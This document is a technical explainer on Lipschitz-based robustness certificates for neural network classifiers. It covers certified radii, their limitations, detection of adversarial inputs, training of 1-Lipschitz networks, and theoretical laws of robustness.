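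5. If the ratio is large and the upper bound is too weak for its purpose, choose a tighter method by size. LipMIP is practical for some tens of neurons, and LipSDP-Neuron for up to a few thousand. ECLipsE suits deep, narrow networks and ECLipsE-Fast wide ones. For a small region, start with Fast-Lip, which costs almost nothing.
6. After running a semidefinite program, check that the solution satisfies the matrix condition. Solvers work with rounded numbers and sometimes stop at a point that slightly violates it. Xu and Sivaranjani make this check at every layer and, if a solution fails, fall back on one that passes.
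7. Report the upper bound, the lower bound and their ratio together, and name the method behind each. Label the output of CLEVER or of a greedy SeqLip search as an estimate, and do not use it as either bound.

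## Turning a bound into a guarantee about perturbed inputs

For a model that outputs a number, a Lipschitz bound L directly guarantees that an input error changes the output by at most L times the size of the error. Suppose a network predicts a current from a measured voltage, and its bound is 2 amperes per volt. If the application can tolerate a shift of 0.1 amperes, it can accept a sensor error of up to 0.05 volts. With several sensors, the size of the error is the norm of the vector of sensor errors, using the same norm as the bound.

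The guarantee covers only the shift in the prediction caused by the sensor error. If the prediction for the correct voltage is already wrong by 0.3 amperes, the total error can reach 0.4 amperes, and the Lipschitz bound does not limit the original 0.3.

A classifier needs a further step, from its scores to its predicted class.

### The certified radius

Let F(x) be the list of scores for an input x, c the predicted class and j any other class. The margin m is the score of c minus the highest other score, and L is a Lipschitz bound on F in the l2 norm. A perturbation δ changes the scores by Δ = F(x + δ) − F(x).

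1. By the definition of L, ‖Δ‖ ≤ L‖δ‖.
2. The gap between the scores of c and j changes by Δ_c − Δ_j.
3. For any two numbers, |Δ_c − Δ_j| ≤ √2 · √(Δ_c² + Δ_j²), and the second root is at most ‖Δ‖. So the gap shrinks by at most √2 L‖δ‖.
4. The gap was at least m to begin with, so it is now at least m − √2 L‖δ‖. This is positive whenever ‖δ‖ < m/(√2 L).
5. Since j was any other class, c stays ahead of all of them.

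The certified radius is therefore

m / (√2 · L).

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama proved this form of the certificate in *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018). The √2 comes from the worst case, in which the top score falls and a rival's score rises by the same amount.

A classifier with scores 3.1, 1.0 and 0.4 has a margin of 2.1, so with L = 1 its certified radius is 2.1/√2, or about 1.48. If the only available bound is 1,024, as with the product bound for the chain of ten blocks, the radius is 0.00145. The chain's true constant was 1, so a loose bound can make the certified radius about a thousand times smaller for the same network.

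For other norms, Luo and colleagues give the radius as m/(2^(1−1/p) · L), with both input and output changes measured in the lp norm. The factor 2^(1−1/p) is 1 for the l1 norm, √2 for l2 and 2 for l-infinity. It is largest for l-infinity because the top score can fall and the rival score can rise, both by the full size of the output change. If a bound uses different norms for input and output, the output norm determines the factor, and the radius is measured in the input norm.

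Tsuzuku and colleagues also give a sharper version for networks whose last layer multiplies by a matrix. If L′ is a Lipschitz bound for the layers before it, and w_c and w_j are the rows that produce the two scores, then a perturbation δ shrinks the gap between the scores by at most L′‖w_c − w_j‖‖δ‖. This helps when the rows are similar. For rows (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), the radius is three times the one from the general formula using the layer's spectral norm. The guaranteed radius is the smallest over all rival classes, and the runner-up does not always have the smallest.

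The margin and the bound must be for the same function. In the example, a softmax turns the scores into probabilities of about 0.84, 0.10 and 0.06. Using these with the softmax's constant of ½ gives a radius of 1.04, which is valid but smaller than 1.48. Dividing the margin of the scores by the constant for the probabilities would give a radius of 2.97, which is not guaranteed.

Errors in the software matter too, because an L that is too small inflates every radius. Brau and colleagues describe how researchers writing a formally verified certifier found exploitable flaws in the reference code of a well-known method. In one demonstration, a model had certificates for 98.42% of the MNIST test images at radius 1.58, yet attacks within that distance succeeded more often than the certificates allowed.

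### Why L alone does not measure robustness

Dividing all the scores in the example by 1,000 gives 0.0031, 0.0010 and 0.0004, and leaves the order of the classes the same for every input. The Lipschitz constant falls from 1 to 0.001, the margin falls from 2.1 to 0.0021, and the radius stays at 1.48. A developer can therefore give a classifier any positive Lipschitz constant by rescaling its scores, without changing any predictions. Readers can't judge a classifier's robustness from a report that L = 0.5 unless the report also gives the margins.

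A large margin is equally uninformative if L is unknown. Brau and colleagues give an example from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. An ordinary network has a margin of 10.2 on one image, but a perturbation of length about 0.07 is enough to remove that margin. A 1-Lipschitz network has a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same image.

For the same reason, limiting L to 1 does not limit which decisions a network can make. *Pay attention to your loss* (2021) proves that for any two-class classifier whose classes are closed sets, there is a 1-Lipschitz function whose sign gives the same answers. For example, subtracting ½ from the steep function in the previous section, ReLU(1000x − 500) − ReLU(1000x − 501), gives a function with Lipschitz constant 1,000 that is negative below x = 0.5005 and positive above. The function x − 0.5005 has the same sign everywhere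 but a constant of 1, and its absolute value is the distance to the boundary. The theorem shows only that such a function exists, and training may not find it.

### Units, image size and norms

A radius is a distance in input space, so how much it lets each input value change depends on how many values change at once. Researchers often report certificates for an l2 radius of 36/255 on 32 × 32 colour images, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Such an image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. If all of them change by t, the perturbation has l2 length t√3,072, or about 55t. The guarantee therefore covers an equal change to every value only up to about 0.65/255, which is less than one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255, but it covers a change of up to 36 steps if only one value changes.

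Converting a certificate between the l2 and l-infinity norms weakens it in either direction. Tsuzuku and colleagues reached a median l2 radius of 1.02 on 28 × 28 images, which guarantees only 0.036 per pixel. They compared this with a method designed for the l-infinity norm, which certified 0.1 per pixel for more than 94% of examples on the same network architecture. But an l-infinity radius of 0.1 guarantees an l2 radius of only 0.1, because an attacker can put the whole perturbation into one pixel. The better certificate therefore depends on whether the attacker is limited in the total l2 size of the perturbation or in the change to each pixel.

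Input normalisation changes the radius. Dividing pixel values by 0.25 quadruples the Lipschitz constant with respect to those values, so a radius of 1.48 computed from the layers alone becomes 0.37 in pixel units. If the software divides the three colour channels by 0.25, 0.22 and 0.20, multiplying the radius by the smallest divisor gives a safe value of 0.30. Subtracting an average from the pixels does not change the radius.

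### Robust networks with large global constants

A global constant can badly understate the robustness of a network that is steep only far from the data. The function with slope 1,000 above is an extreme case. At x = 0.1 its value is −0.5, so the global constant certifies a radius of 0.0005, although the boundary is 0.4 away. (A classifier that uses the sign of a single number needs no √2.)

A local bound solves this problem. The function is flat between −0.29 and 0.49, so the local constant is zero and the certificate covers the whole interval, a radius of 0.39 around x = 0.1. A local bound holds only inside its region, so for a ball of radius R with local bound L_R, the certified radius is the smaller of R and m/(√2 L_R). With the same margin of 2.1 as before, if L_R is 2 for R = 0.5 and 4 for R = 1, the certified radius is 0.5 for the smaller ball and only 0.37 for the larger one. Trying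 several values of R can therefore give a larger certified radius.

How much the choice between global and local matters is an empirical question. On an ordinarily trained network, Tsuzuku and colleagues could certify a median radius of 0.012, while an attack succeeded at a median distance of 0.97, about eighty times as far. They estimated how much of this gap each step contributed:

- Their Lipschitz bound was about 40 times the global constant.
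- The global constant was 1.13 times the local one.
- The local constant still understated the distance reached by the attack by a factor of 1.82.

Most of the loss therefore came from the loose bound, and hardly any from using a global constant. The factor of 40 may be too high, because they estimated the true constants from the steepest gradients they found. After they trained the network for large certified margins, the three factors fell to 1.42, 1.02 and 1.15, and the median certified radius rose to 1.02.

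### What the certificate leaves out

The certificate proves that a prediction is stable, but the prediction can still be wrong. If a classifier labels an image of a lorry as a ship, a radius of 0.5 means that it also labels every input within 0.5 of that image as a ship. A classifier that gives the same output for every input has L = 0 and an infinite radius everywhere.

Certified robust accuracy counts an input only if the score of its true class exceeds every other score by more than √2 Lε, where ε is the stated radius. A constant classifier therefore gets only 10% when there are ten equally common classes. But this accuracy is measured on test images with known labels, and a certificate for a new image is not evidence that the classifier's answer is right.

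*Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (Massena, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial remedy. Conformal prediction returns a set of labels instead of one. It gives each label a score for how badly it fits the input, and uses held-out examples with known labels to choose a threshold. The set contains every label whose score is below the threshold, and includes the true label with a chosen probability, such as 90%. An attacker could change the input so that the true label's score rises above the threshold. A Lipschitz bound on the scores limits how far an attack of size ε can raise them, so one can keep every label whose score might have been below the threshold before the attack. For example, if the threshold is 0.8, the bound is 1 and ε is 0.1, a label with score 0.85 stays in because its score could have been as low as 0.75 before the attack. The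 set then includes the true label with the chosen probability even under attack. That probability is an average over inputs, so it may not hold for a particular kind of image, and keeping the extra labels makes the sets larger.

Many everyday changes are also far outside the certified ball. Slightly brightening a 32 × 32 colour image by raising every value by 0.05 is a change with an l2 length of 2.8, about twenty times 36/255. Moving a white vertical line one pixel to the right on a black 28 × 28 image changes 56 pixels from one extreme to the other, a length of 7.5. Rotations, fog and rain also usually change many pixels at once. A network may handle all of these well, but evidence of that has to come from tests or a different kind of certificate.

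### When stability is itself an error

Some changes to the input should change the output. If the true output rises from 0 to 10 as the input goes from 0 to 2, a model with L = 1 can rise by at most 2, so it must be wrong by at least 4 at one end. A smaller constant is better only as long as the model can still fit the quantity it predicts.

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) showed that the same thing happens to classifiers, by finding small changes that alter what a person sees but not the prediction. In one case, changing 20 pixels turned a handwritten 3 into a 5.

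One of their targets was a digit classifier with a certified robust accuracy of 87% at an l-infinity radius of 0.4, on a pixel scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Their program took a test image, searched for the most similar image of another digit after small rotations and shifts, and moved the test image towards it within that radius. One of the researchers also altered 50 images by hand. Forty people labelled the results. The classifier's labels matched theirs on 63% of the automatic examples (the paper's introduction gives 60%) and on 12% of the handmade ones.

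The proof behind the 87% is correct, but it was a mistake to assume that an image still shows the same digit whenever no pixel changes by more than 0.4. That limit is very large, because at 0.5 an attacker could turn every image into the same uniform grey.

No single radius suits every change to a natural photograph. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple using a perturbation of l2 length 19, while random noise of the same length was imperceptible. A classifier should change its label for the pineapple but not for the noise. They also proved that building a distance that always agrees with human labels is as hard as building a perfect classifier, because such a distance would make it possible to label any image by its nearest labelled example.

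Certificates for small radii cover few changes that alter what a person sees. An l2 radius of 36/255, for example, is less than a hundredth of the length of the pineapple perturbation. But the network may still handle larger changes badly. Tramèr and colleagues found that even models trained to resist l-infinity changes below 0.1 did worse on their larger examples than a model with no defence. Training on rotated and shifted digits helped, though models trained against large perturbations still did worse than the undefended one. A larger certified radius is therefore an improvement only up to the point where the right answer changes, and someone who knows the task has to judge where that is.

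### Other ways to get robustness

Brau and colleagues compare Lipschitz certificates with three alternatives. Adversarial training trains the network on attacked versions of its images. This can make attacks much harder, but it uses only the perturbations an attack happens to find, so it proves nothing about the rest. Complete verification determines exactly whether any perturbation within a given radius changes the network's classification of a particular input. However, the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, the solver must start again for each input, and verification doesn't make the network more robust. Randomized smoothing classifies many copies of the input with Gaussian noise added and takes a majority vote. It works with any classifier, but each prediction needs many passes through the network, and the guarantee holds only with high probability. A Lipschitz certificate is certain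 and takes a single pass once L is known, but the certified radius is usually tiny unless the network's designers planned for it.

Smoothing is closer to the Lipschitz approach than it looks. Let p be the probability that the classifier picks a given class when the noise has standard deviation σ, and let Ψ⁻¹ be the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Then Ψ⁻¹(p), as a function of the input, has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ, however steep the original classifier is. If p_A and p_B belong to the two most likely classes, the certified radius is

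(σ/2) · (Ψ⁻¹(p_A) − Ψ⁻¹(p_B)).

This is again a margin divided by a Lipschitz bound. With σ = 0.25 and probabilities of 90% and 10%, the result is 0.32. In practice one has to estimate the probabilities from samples, so the guarantee is not certain.

### Rejecting inputs to an already trained classifier

Someone who cannot retrain a classifier may still be able to reject suspicious inputs, and *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses Lipschitz margins to identify them. If an attacker moves a clean input x by at most ε and the resulting input z has a different predicted class, then x lies within ε of z, so the certified radius of z is at most ε and its margin is at most √2 Lε. A detector that rejects every input with a margin of at most √2 Lε therefore catches all such attacks, but it also rejects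 some clean inputs.

On SortNet, a 1-Lipschitz network for CIFAR-10, this rule detected every attack. It rejected 10.5% of clean images at ε = 0.1, 31.5% at 0.3 and 95% at 1.0. Zhang and colleagues report that a rule based on SortNet's own certified radius rejects far more of them, 59% at ε = 0.3. But the two rules are identical if they use the same norm and the same L, so the difference must come from how each one computes the radius.

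An ordinary pre-trained network has no useful global bound, so Zhang and colleagues estimate L separately for each input. Their simpler detector runs a ten-step attack of size at most ε on the incoming input and measures the margin by which the original class is ahead before and after the attack. It estimates L as the drop in margin divided by √2 ε, and rejects the input if the two margins add up to at most √2 ε times this estimate. That product equals the drop in margin, so the estimate cancels out and the detector rejects an input exactly when the second margin is zero or negative, which means its own attack changed the prediction.

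This explains why false alarms are common. A clean image triggers one whenever the ten-step attack can find an adversarial example within ε, which is true of many images on ordinary networks. A second detector also searches for a nearby point with a larger margin and uses it in the estimate. Its results on three pre-trained networks were as follows.

| Network and data | ε (l2) | Successful attacks caught | Clean images rejected | Attacks that met the condition for a proof |
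|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 100% | 29.9% | 75.0% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 100% | 93.6% | 78.8% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.1 | 99.7% | 9.4% | 63.8% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 1.0 | 99.8% | 53.5% | 76.3% |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.1 | 100% | 3.6% | 63.0% |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 1.0 | 99.3% | 26.6% | 77.5% |

Adversarial training of the CIFAR-10 network cut the false alarms at ε = 0.5 from 93.6% to 32.2%, as expected if these alarms come from clean images that are easy to attack.

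The last column is weaker evidence than the word "certified" suggests. It gives the share of attacks for which the estimate of L was large enough for the proof to apply. Checking this requires the clean original, which the owner of a deployed classifier does not have, so the owner cannot tell which rejections the proof covers. The share also depends on the attack. When Zhang and colleagues designed attacks to evade the detector, the share fell from 75% to 8.5% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.1, although the detector still caught every attack. Using a larger estimate of L, taken from several trial attacks, raised the share to 77.5% but added two percentage points to the false alarm rate in tests with ordinary attacks.

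The second detector took 0.42 seconds per ImageNet image, compared with 3.76 seconds for randomized smoothing. It is much less useful against l-infinity attacks. On CIFAR-10, with a limit of 2/255 per pixel value, it rejected 90.5% of clean images.

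## Training a network to have a small constant

Designers can get much larger certified radii by controlling the Lipschitz constant during training than by bounding it afterwards. Most designers who do this build 1-Lipschitz networks. If every layer has a constant of at most 1, the product bound for the whole network is also at most 1, with no need to compute it. A different constant would work equally well, because rescaling the scores does not change the certificates.

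### Why orthogonal weights keep the bound tight

A product bound of 1 is loose if the true constant is far below 1. Suppose one layer multiplies its two inputs by 1 and 0.5, and the next multiplies them by 0.5 and 1. Each layer has spectral norm 1, so the product bound is 1, but together they halve every input, so the true constant is 0.5. With ten such pairs, the true constant is about 0.001 and the product bound is still 1. The certified radius shrinks as well, because the margins shrink with the true constant but are still divided by 1.

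A square matrix W is orthogonal if WᵀW = I, where I is the identity matrix. All its singular values are then 1, so it rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths. The product of any number of orthogonal matrices is also orthogonal. A stack of such linear layers therefore has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1, which equals the product bound.

### A penalty that pulls towards orthogonality

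In *Parseval Networks*, Cisse and colleagues added a term to the training loss for each weight matrix:

(β/2) · ‖WᵀW − I‖²,

where the norm is the Frobenius norm and β sets the strength. The term is zero exactly when WᵀW = I. Brau and colleagues point out that gradient descent on this penalty alone, with the right step size, is a classical algorithm for orthogonalising a matrix. Each step turns a singular value s into s(3 − s²)/2, so a value of 0.5 becomes 0.688, 0.869, 0.975 and then 0.999.

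During training, however, the weights settle at a compromise between the penalty and the classification loss. If each of twenty layers ends up with a spectral norm of 1.05, the product of the norms is 2.65. A penalty alone therefore does not guarantee any particular Lipschitz bound, and its user still has to compute one for the trained network and use that number in the certificate.

### Weights that satisfy the constraint by construction

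With a parameterisation, the optimiser adjusts a free matrix θ, and a fixed formula turns θ into the layer's weights. The formula makes the layer 1-Lipschitz for every θ, so ordinary gradient descent on θ cannot break the constraint. In the table, A is θ − θᵀ, and D is a diagonal matrix whose i-th entry is the sum of the absolute values in row i of θᵀθ.

| Method | Weights W, or the whole layer | What the formula ensures |
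|---|---|---|
| Spectral normalisation | W = θ / ‖θ‖, with the spectral norm | largest singular value is 1 |
| Cayley transform | W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹ | W is orthogonal |
| Matrix exponential | W = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + … | W is orthogonal |
| AOL (almost-orthogonal layer) | W = θD^(−1/2) | no singular value exceeds 1 |
| SLL (SDP-based Lipschitz layer) | x − 2θD⁻¹ ReLU(θᵀx + b) | the layer is 1-Lipschitz |
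| Sandwich | √2 Pᵀ ReLU(√2 Qx + b), where PPᵀ + QQᵀ = I | the layer is 1-Lipschitz |

The simplest method is spectral normalisation, which Miyato and colleagues proposed in 2018 for image generators. It divides the whole weight matrix W by an estimate of its largest singular value, so the smaller singular values stay just as small relative to the largest. For example, it turns the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 1) into one with rows (1, 0) and (0, ⅓), which shrinks the second input by a factor of three. The estimate usually comes from power iteration, which approaches the spectral norm from below, so the norm of the normalised matrix can end up slightly above 1.

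The Cayley transform and the matrix exponential produce orthogonal matrices because Aᵀ = −A. For the exponential, the transpose of exp(A) is exp(−A), which is its inverse, and a matrix whose transpose is its inverse is orthogonal. If θ has rows (0, 1) and (0, 0), the Cayley transform gives a rotation by 90 degrees, and the exponential gives a rotation by one radian, about 57 degrees, in the opposite direction.

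AOL needs neither an inverse nor a series. In the matrix D − θᵀθ, each diagonal entry is at least the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. A symmetric matrix with this property has no negative eigenvalues, so W never lengthens a vector.

The proof for SLL uses this fact together with the slope constraint behind LipSDP. Let Δx be a change in the layer's input, Δvᵢ the resulting change in the input of neuron i, and Δzᵢ the change in its output. The squared length of the change in the layer's output is then at most

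‖Δx‖² − 4 Σ Δzᵢ(Δvᵢ − Δzᵢ)/Dᵢ,

and the slope constraint ensures that no term of the sum is negative. The Sandwich layer has a similar proof. Brau and colleagues print its formula without the two factors of √2, which would give a ReLU layer a constant of at most ½ and weaken the signal at every layer.

A Fourier transform turns a convolution that wraps around at the image edges into a separate matrix multiplication for each frequency, and one can then apply the Cayley transform to each of those matrices. This requires computing a Fourier transform and its inverse in every layer, even after training.

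Designers can also constrain several layers together. *LDLT L-Lipschitz Network* (Juston, Sreenivas and colleagues, 2025) derives formulas for the weights of a whole residual block from LipSDP's matrix condition, so that the weights always satisfy it. The paper reports accuracy gains of 3% to 13% over SLL on 121 tabular datasets.

### An optimiser that never leaves the orthogonal matrices

An ordinary gradient step adds a small matrix to W, and the sum is generally no longer orthogonal. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) instead uses an optimiser that multiplies W by a small rotation. In its simplest form, one step works as follows.

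1. Compute the ordinary gradient G of the loss with respect to W.
2. Form B = ½(WᵀG − GᵀW), which satisfies Bᵀ = −B.
3. Replace W by W · exp(−ηB), where η is the step size.

The exponential is orthogonal, so the new W is too. For a 2 × 2 rotation matrix, the step simply changes the angle.

Computing a matrix exponential at every step would be slow, but the steps are small, so Hu and colleagues usually keep only the first few terms of the series. They replace W with the nearest orthogonal matrix after each pass through the training data because the errors add up. Without this correction, certified robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 36/255 fell from 73.2% to 72.3%. Brau and colleagues caution that LipNeXt trains with low-precision numbers, so the validity of its constant depends on the arithmetic of the whole computation. Anyone relying on the certificate should check the spectral norms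 of the final weights.

Brau and colleagues know of no such optimiser for convolution kernels, and LipNeXt avoids convolutions. Hu and colleagues proved that, with wrap-around edges, a convolution on a single channel preserves all lengths only if its kernel has one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the image and may flip its sign. Their network therefore shifts a quarter of its channels by one position and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. Without the shifts, accuracy on unperturbed CIFAR-10 images (clean accuracy) dropped from 85.0% to 62.2%.

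### Activations that preserve length

Orthogonal weights preserve lengths, but the ReLU sets every negative entry to zero. This also shrinks the gradient with respect to the input, so a deep ReLU network with orthogonal weights can be much flatter than its Lipschitz bound of 1 allows.

Limiting the norm of each weight matrix can restrict which functions a network represents, even when their slope is permitted. For example, a ReLU network can compute |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), but both weight matrices then have spectral norm √2. Scaling each down to norm 1 gives |x|/2, which has half the permitted slope. Anil, Lucas and Grosse proved in 2019 that ReLU networks with such norm limits cannot represent the absolute value while preserving the norm of the gradient.

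"Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation" introduced GroupSort, an activation that divides the entries of a vector into groups and sorts each group. Sorting only rearranges entries, so it preserves the vector's Euclidean norm. With groups of two, GroupSort is called MaxMin. If the first layer outputs (x, −x)/√2, sorting gives (|x|, −|x|)/√2, and a last layer with weights (1, −1)/√2 returns |x|.

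Anil and colleagues also proved that norm-constrained GroupSort networks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function that has a single output. Brau and colleagues note that the proof constrains l-infinity norms and does not carry over directly to the l2 norm, which most certificates use. Murari and colleagues showed in 2025 that residual 1-Lipschitz networks can also approximate any such function using ReLUs. The residual connection lets a ReLU layer compute an absolute value, up to sign. For example, an SLL layer with one input, θ = 1 and b = 0 computes x − 2 ReLU(x), which equals −|x|.

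LipNeXt takes the absolute value of three quarters of the entries and leaves the rest unchanged. This raised certified robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only half a percentage point compared with MaxMin.

### A loss that rewards margin

A 1-Lipschitz network can classify every training image correctly and still have certificates close to zero, because the radius also depends on the margin. At L = 1, certifying a radius ε of 36/255 takes a margin of √2 × 0.141, or about 0.20. The hinge loss penalises exactly the shortfall:

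max(0, √2 Lε − M),

where M is the score of the true class minus the highest other score. A margin of 0.3 costs nothing, and a margin of 0.05 costs 0.15.

The more common choice modifies the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the softmax assigns to the true class. The modified loss subtracts an offset, typically √2 Lε, from the true class's score and divides all the scores by a temperature t before applying the softmax. With the offset, an image counts as correct during training only if its true class leads by more than the required margin. LipNeXt uses a variant, EMMA, whose offset for each image depends on which class is the runner-up.

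The temperature matters because a 1-Lipschitz network cannot freely enlarge its scores. With two classes, no offset and a margin of 0.3, the softmax gives the true class a probability of 57% at t = 1 and 99.8% at t = 0.05. At t = 1, images whose margins are already wide enough still have a large loss, so training keeps widening those margins. At the lower temperature, these images add almost nothing to the loss, and training concentrates on the remaining mistakes.

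In *Pay attention to your loss*, Béthune and colleagues analysed how the temperature in the cross-entropy loss affects the best 1-Lipschitz classifier. As the temperature rises, this classifier approaches the one with the largest average margin, where misclassified inputs have negative margins. That classifier can be barely better than chance even if the classes do not overlap. As the temperature falls, the best classifier approaches the highest accuracy on the training data, but the network then needs more data to do equally well on new images. They argue that the default t = 1 is partly why 1-Lipschitz networks have a reputation for inaccuracy. With a well-chosen loss, a small 1-Lipschitz network reached 88.2% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. Another reached 99.96% on CIFAR-100 training images with random labels, so the constraint did not stop it from memorising arbitrary answers.

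They also proved that if an unconstrained network's cross-entropy training loss tends to zero on data with at least two classes, its Lipschitz constant L tends to infinity. For example, suppose a model with one weight, f(x) = wx, has to separate −1 from 1. Any positive w classifies both correctly, but the loss is log(1 + e^(−w)), which is 0.31 at w = 1 and 0.00005 at w = 10, and never reaches zero. In their experiment on MNIST, the spectral norm of the weights grew fivefold over 25 passes through the data, while accuracy on held-out images stayed at about 99%. A large L may thus be only a sign of long training. In the one-weight model, the margins grow as fast as L, so the distance to the decision boundary never changes.

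A designer who fixes t = 1 has to choose L instead, which has the same effect. In *LiST*, Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) choose L to make the network calibrated, so that, for example, 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are right. After each pass through the training data, they find the temperature T that best calibrates the network on held-out images and divide L by T. This lowers L if the network is overconfident and raises it if the network is underconfident. When they compared fixed values of L, calibration was best at about 32, and that network was much more accurate than the one with L = 1.

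A network with a small L cannot give confident probabilities near a boundary. Suppose there are two classes, and the true probability of one rises from 5% to 95% between two inputs 0.1 apart. A softmax network needs an L of at least 42 to match those probabilities. Rescaling the scores after training can correct the network's confidence, but not its robustness.

### How accurate these networks are

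LipNeXt's largest models gave the following results. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, Tiny-ImageNet has 200 and ImageNet has 1,000. The last three columns give certified robust accuracy at the stated l2 radius.

| Training data | Parameters | Clean accuracy | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| CIFAR-10 and generated images | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |
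| CIFAR-100 | 256 million | 57.4% | 44.1% | 31.9% | 22.2% |
| CIFAR-100 and generated images | 512 million | 63.6% | 55.2% | 39.2% | 28.3% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 256 million | 45.5% | 35.0% | 25.9% | 18.0% |
| ImageNet | 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% | – | – |

Hu and colleagues trained a separate model with two billion parameters for a radius of 1 on ImageNet. It certified 22.4% of images and had a clean accuracy of 41.0%. The earlier LiResNet, with 51 million parameters, certified 14.2%.

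Unconstrained networks remain far more accurate on clean images. By 2021 the best had passed 99% on CIFAR-10 and 90% on ImageNet, helped by much larger training sets. A standard ResNet-50 is a fairer comparison, since it has about 25 million parameters and reaches roughly 76% on ImageNet without extra data. LipNeXt has about eighty times as many parameters and reaches 57.0%, about 19 points lower.

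Among networks trained without extra data, some older ones certify more CIFAR-10 images than newer ones at the largest radius, 108/255. AOL certifies 49.0% and SLL 47.1%, but their clean accuracies are only 71.6% and 73.3%. The loss parameters control this trade-off between clean accuracy and certified accuracy at large radii.

### What extra data and scale did

If the training set is small, adding parameters can lower certified robust accuracy at some radii. On CIFAR-10 without generated images, increasing LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters raised its clean accuracy from 81.5% to 85.0% but lowered its certified robust accuracy at 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. Hu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. When images from a diffusion model were added to the training set, increasing the network from 256 to 512 million parameters improved the results at all three radii.

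Extra data also narrows the differences between methods. Hu and colleagues list results for seven earlier ways of building the layers, all in networks of 59 to 83 million parameters trained with generated images. At a perturbation radius of 36/255 on CIFAR-10, these networks have certified robust accuracies between 76.4% and 78.3%. LiResNet, which relies on a penalty, reached 78.1%. When the data are the same, the parameterisation seems to matter little for accuracy, so the choice can depend on how much computation training takes. Prach and Lampert, cited by Brau and colleagues, found that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set added about 5% to certified robust accuracy.

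On ImageNet, adding generated training images and using a larger network raised the share of certified images by similar amounts. BRONet, an earlier 1-Lipschitz network with 86 million parameters, certified 37.6% of images at a radius of 36/255, or 40.7% with generated training images. LipNeXt, which has 23 times as many parameters, certified 41.2% without generated images.

Hu and colleagues studied scale more closely on 400 of the ImageNet classes, at a radius of 1. With the depth fixed at 32 layers, they widened the network from 64 million to one billion parameters. Certified robust accuracy rose from 22.9% to 30.0%, gaining 1.6 to 2.0 points with each doubling and showing no sign of levelling off. If that rate continued, another tenfold increase would add about six points. Extra depth helped only up to about 64 layers.

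### Is the accuracy cost fundamental?

A 1-Lipschitz function can represent any decision boundary, so the constraint itself does not rule out accurate classifiers. If inputs of different classes are always more than 2ε apart, some 1-Lipschitz function classifies all of them correctly with a certified radius of ε for each. Béthune and colleagues cite evidence that the classes of CIFAR-10 and MNIST do not overlap. They attribute the lower accuracy of constrained networks to the loss function and the limits of training.

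Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, showed that finding such a function can require a very large model. Their theorem concerns n training examples with d input values each, and a family of models with p parameters. If some model in the family has a mean squared training error of at most σ² − a, where σ² is the noise in the labels and a is positive, then with high probability its Lipschitz constant satisfies

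L ≥ (a/σ) · √(nd/p),

up to a constant and logarithmic factors. A model with about as many parameters as examples must therefore have a constant of order √d, and a constant of order 1 takes about nd parameters. For MNIST, with 60,000 images of 784 pixels, √d is 28 and nd is 47 million.

Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, restate the three assumptions. The labels contain real noise, so that even the best prediction has some error. The model's output depends on its parameters in a Lipschitz way, and no parameter is larger than a polynomial in n and d. And the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, or come from a mixture of distributions that do. Isoperimetry means that any function with constant L is almost always close to its average:

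P(|f(x) − average| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−dt²/(2cL²)),

where c is a constant of the distribution. Gaussian inputs with a typical length of 1 are an example.

The proof is easiest to follow when the labels are random and equal to 1 or −1.

1. Take one fixed function with constant L. By isoperimetry it cannot be near 1 often and also near −1 often. One of the two has a probability of at most about exp(−d/L²).
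2. Both labels occur many times, so the probability that this function fits all n examples is at most about exp(−nd/L²).
3. A family with p parameters behaves roughly like a collection of exp(p) separate functions. The probability that any of them fits is at most about exp(p − nd/L²).
4. This is tiny unless p is at least about nd/L², which rearranges to L ≥ √(nd/p).

The bound is nearly the best possible, because n(d + 1) parameters are enough to place a smooth bump at each training point and fit all the labels with a Lipschitz constant of order 1. Training a large network and distilling it into a small one can improve the trade-off by at most a factor logarithmic in the large network's size. The bound does not apply if training stops before the error falls below the noise level, as Bubeck and Sellke acknowledge. They left open the case of two-layer networks with weights of any size, which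 *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) addresses.

The theorem concerns the constant of a regression model. For a classifier, L alone is uninformative, so *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with the average distance from an input to the decision boundary. Under similar assumptions, if a classifier fits its training data better than the label noise should allow, this average distance is at most about √(p/(nd)) when d is large, up to constants. Keeping the distance from shrinking as d grows therefore also takes about nd parameters. In the paper's experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, wider networks had larger average distances and higher test accuracy.

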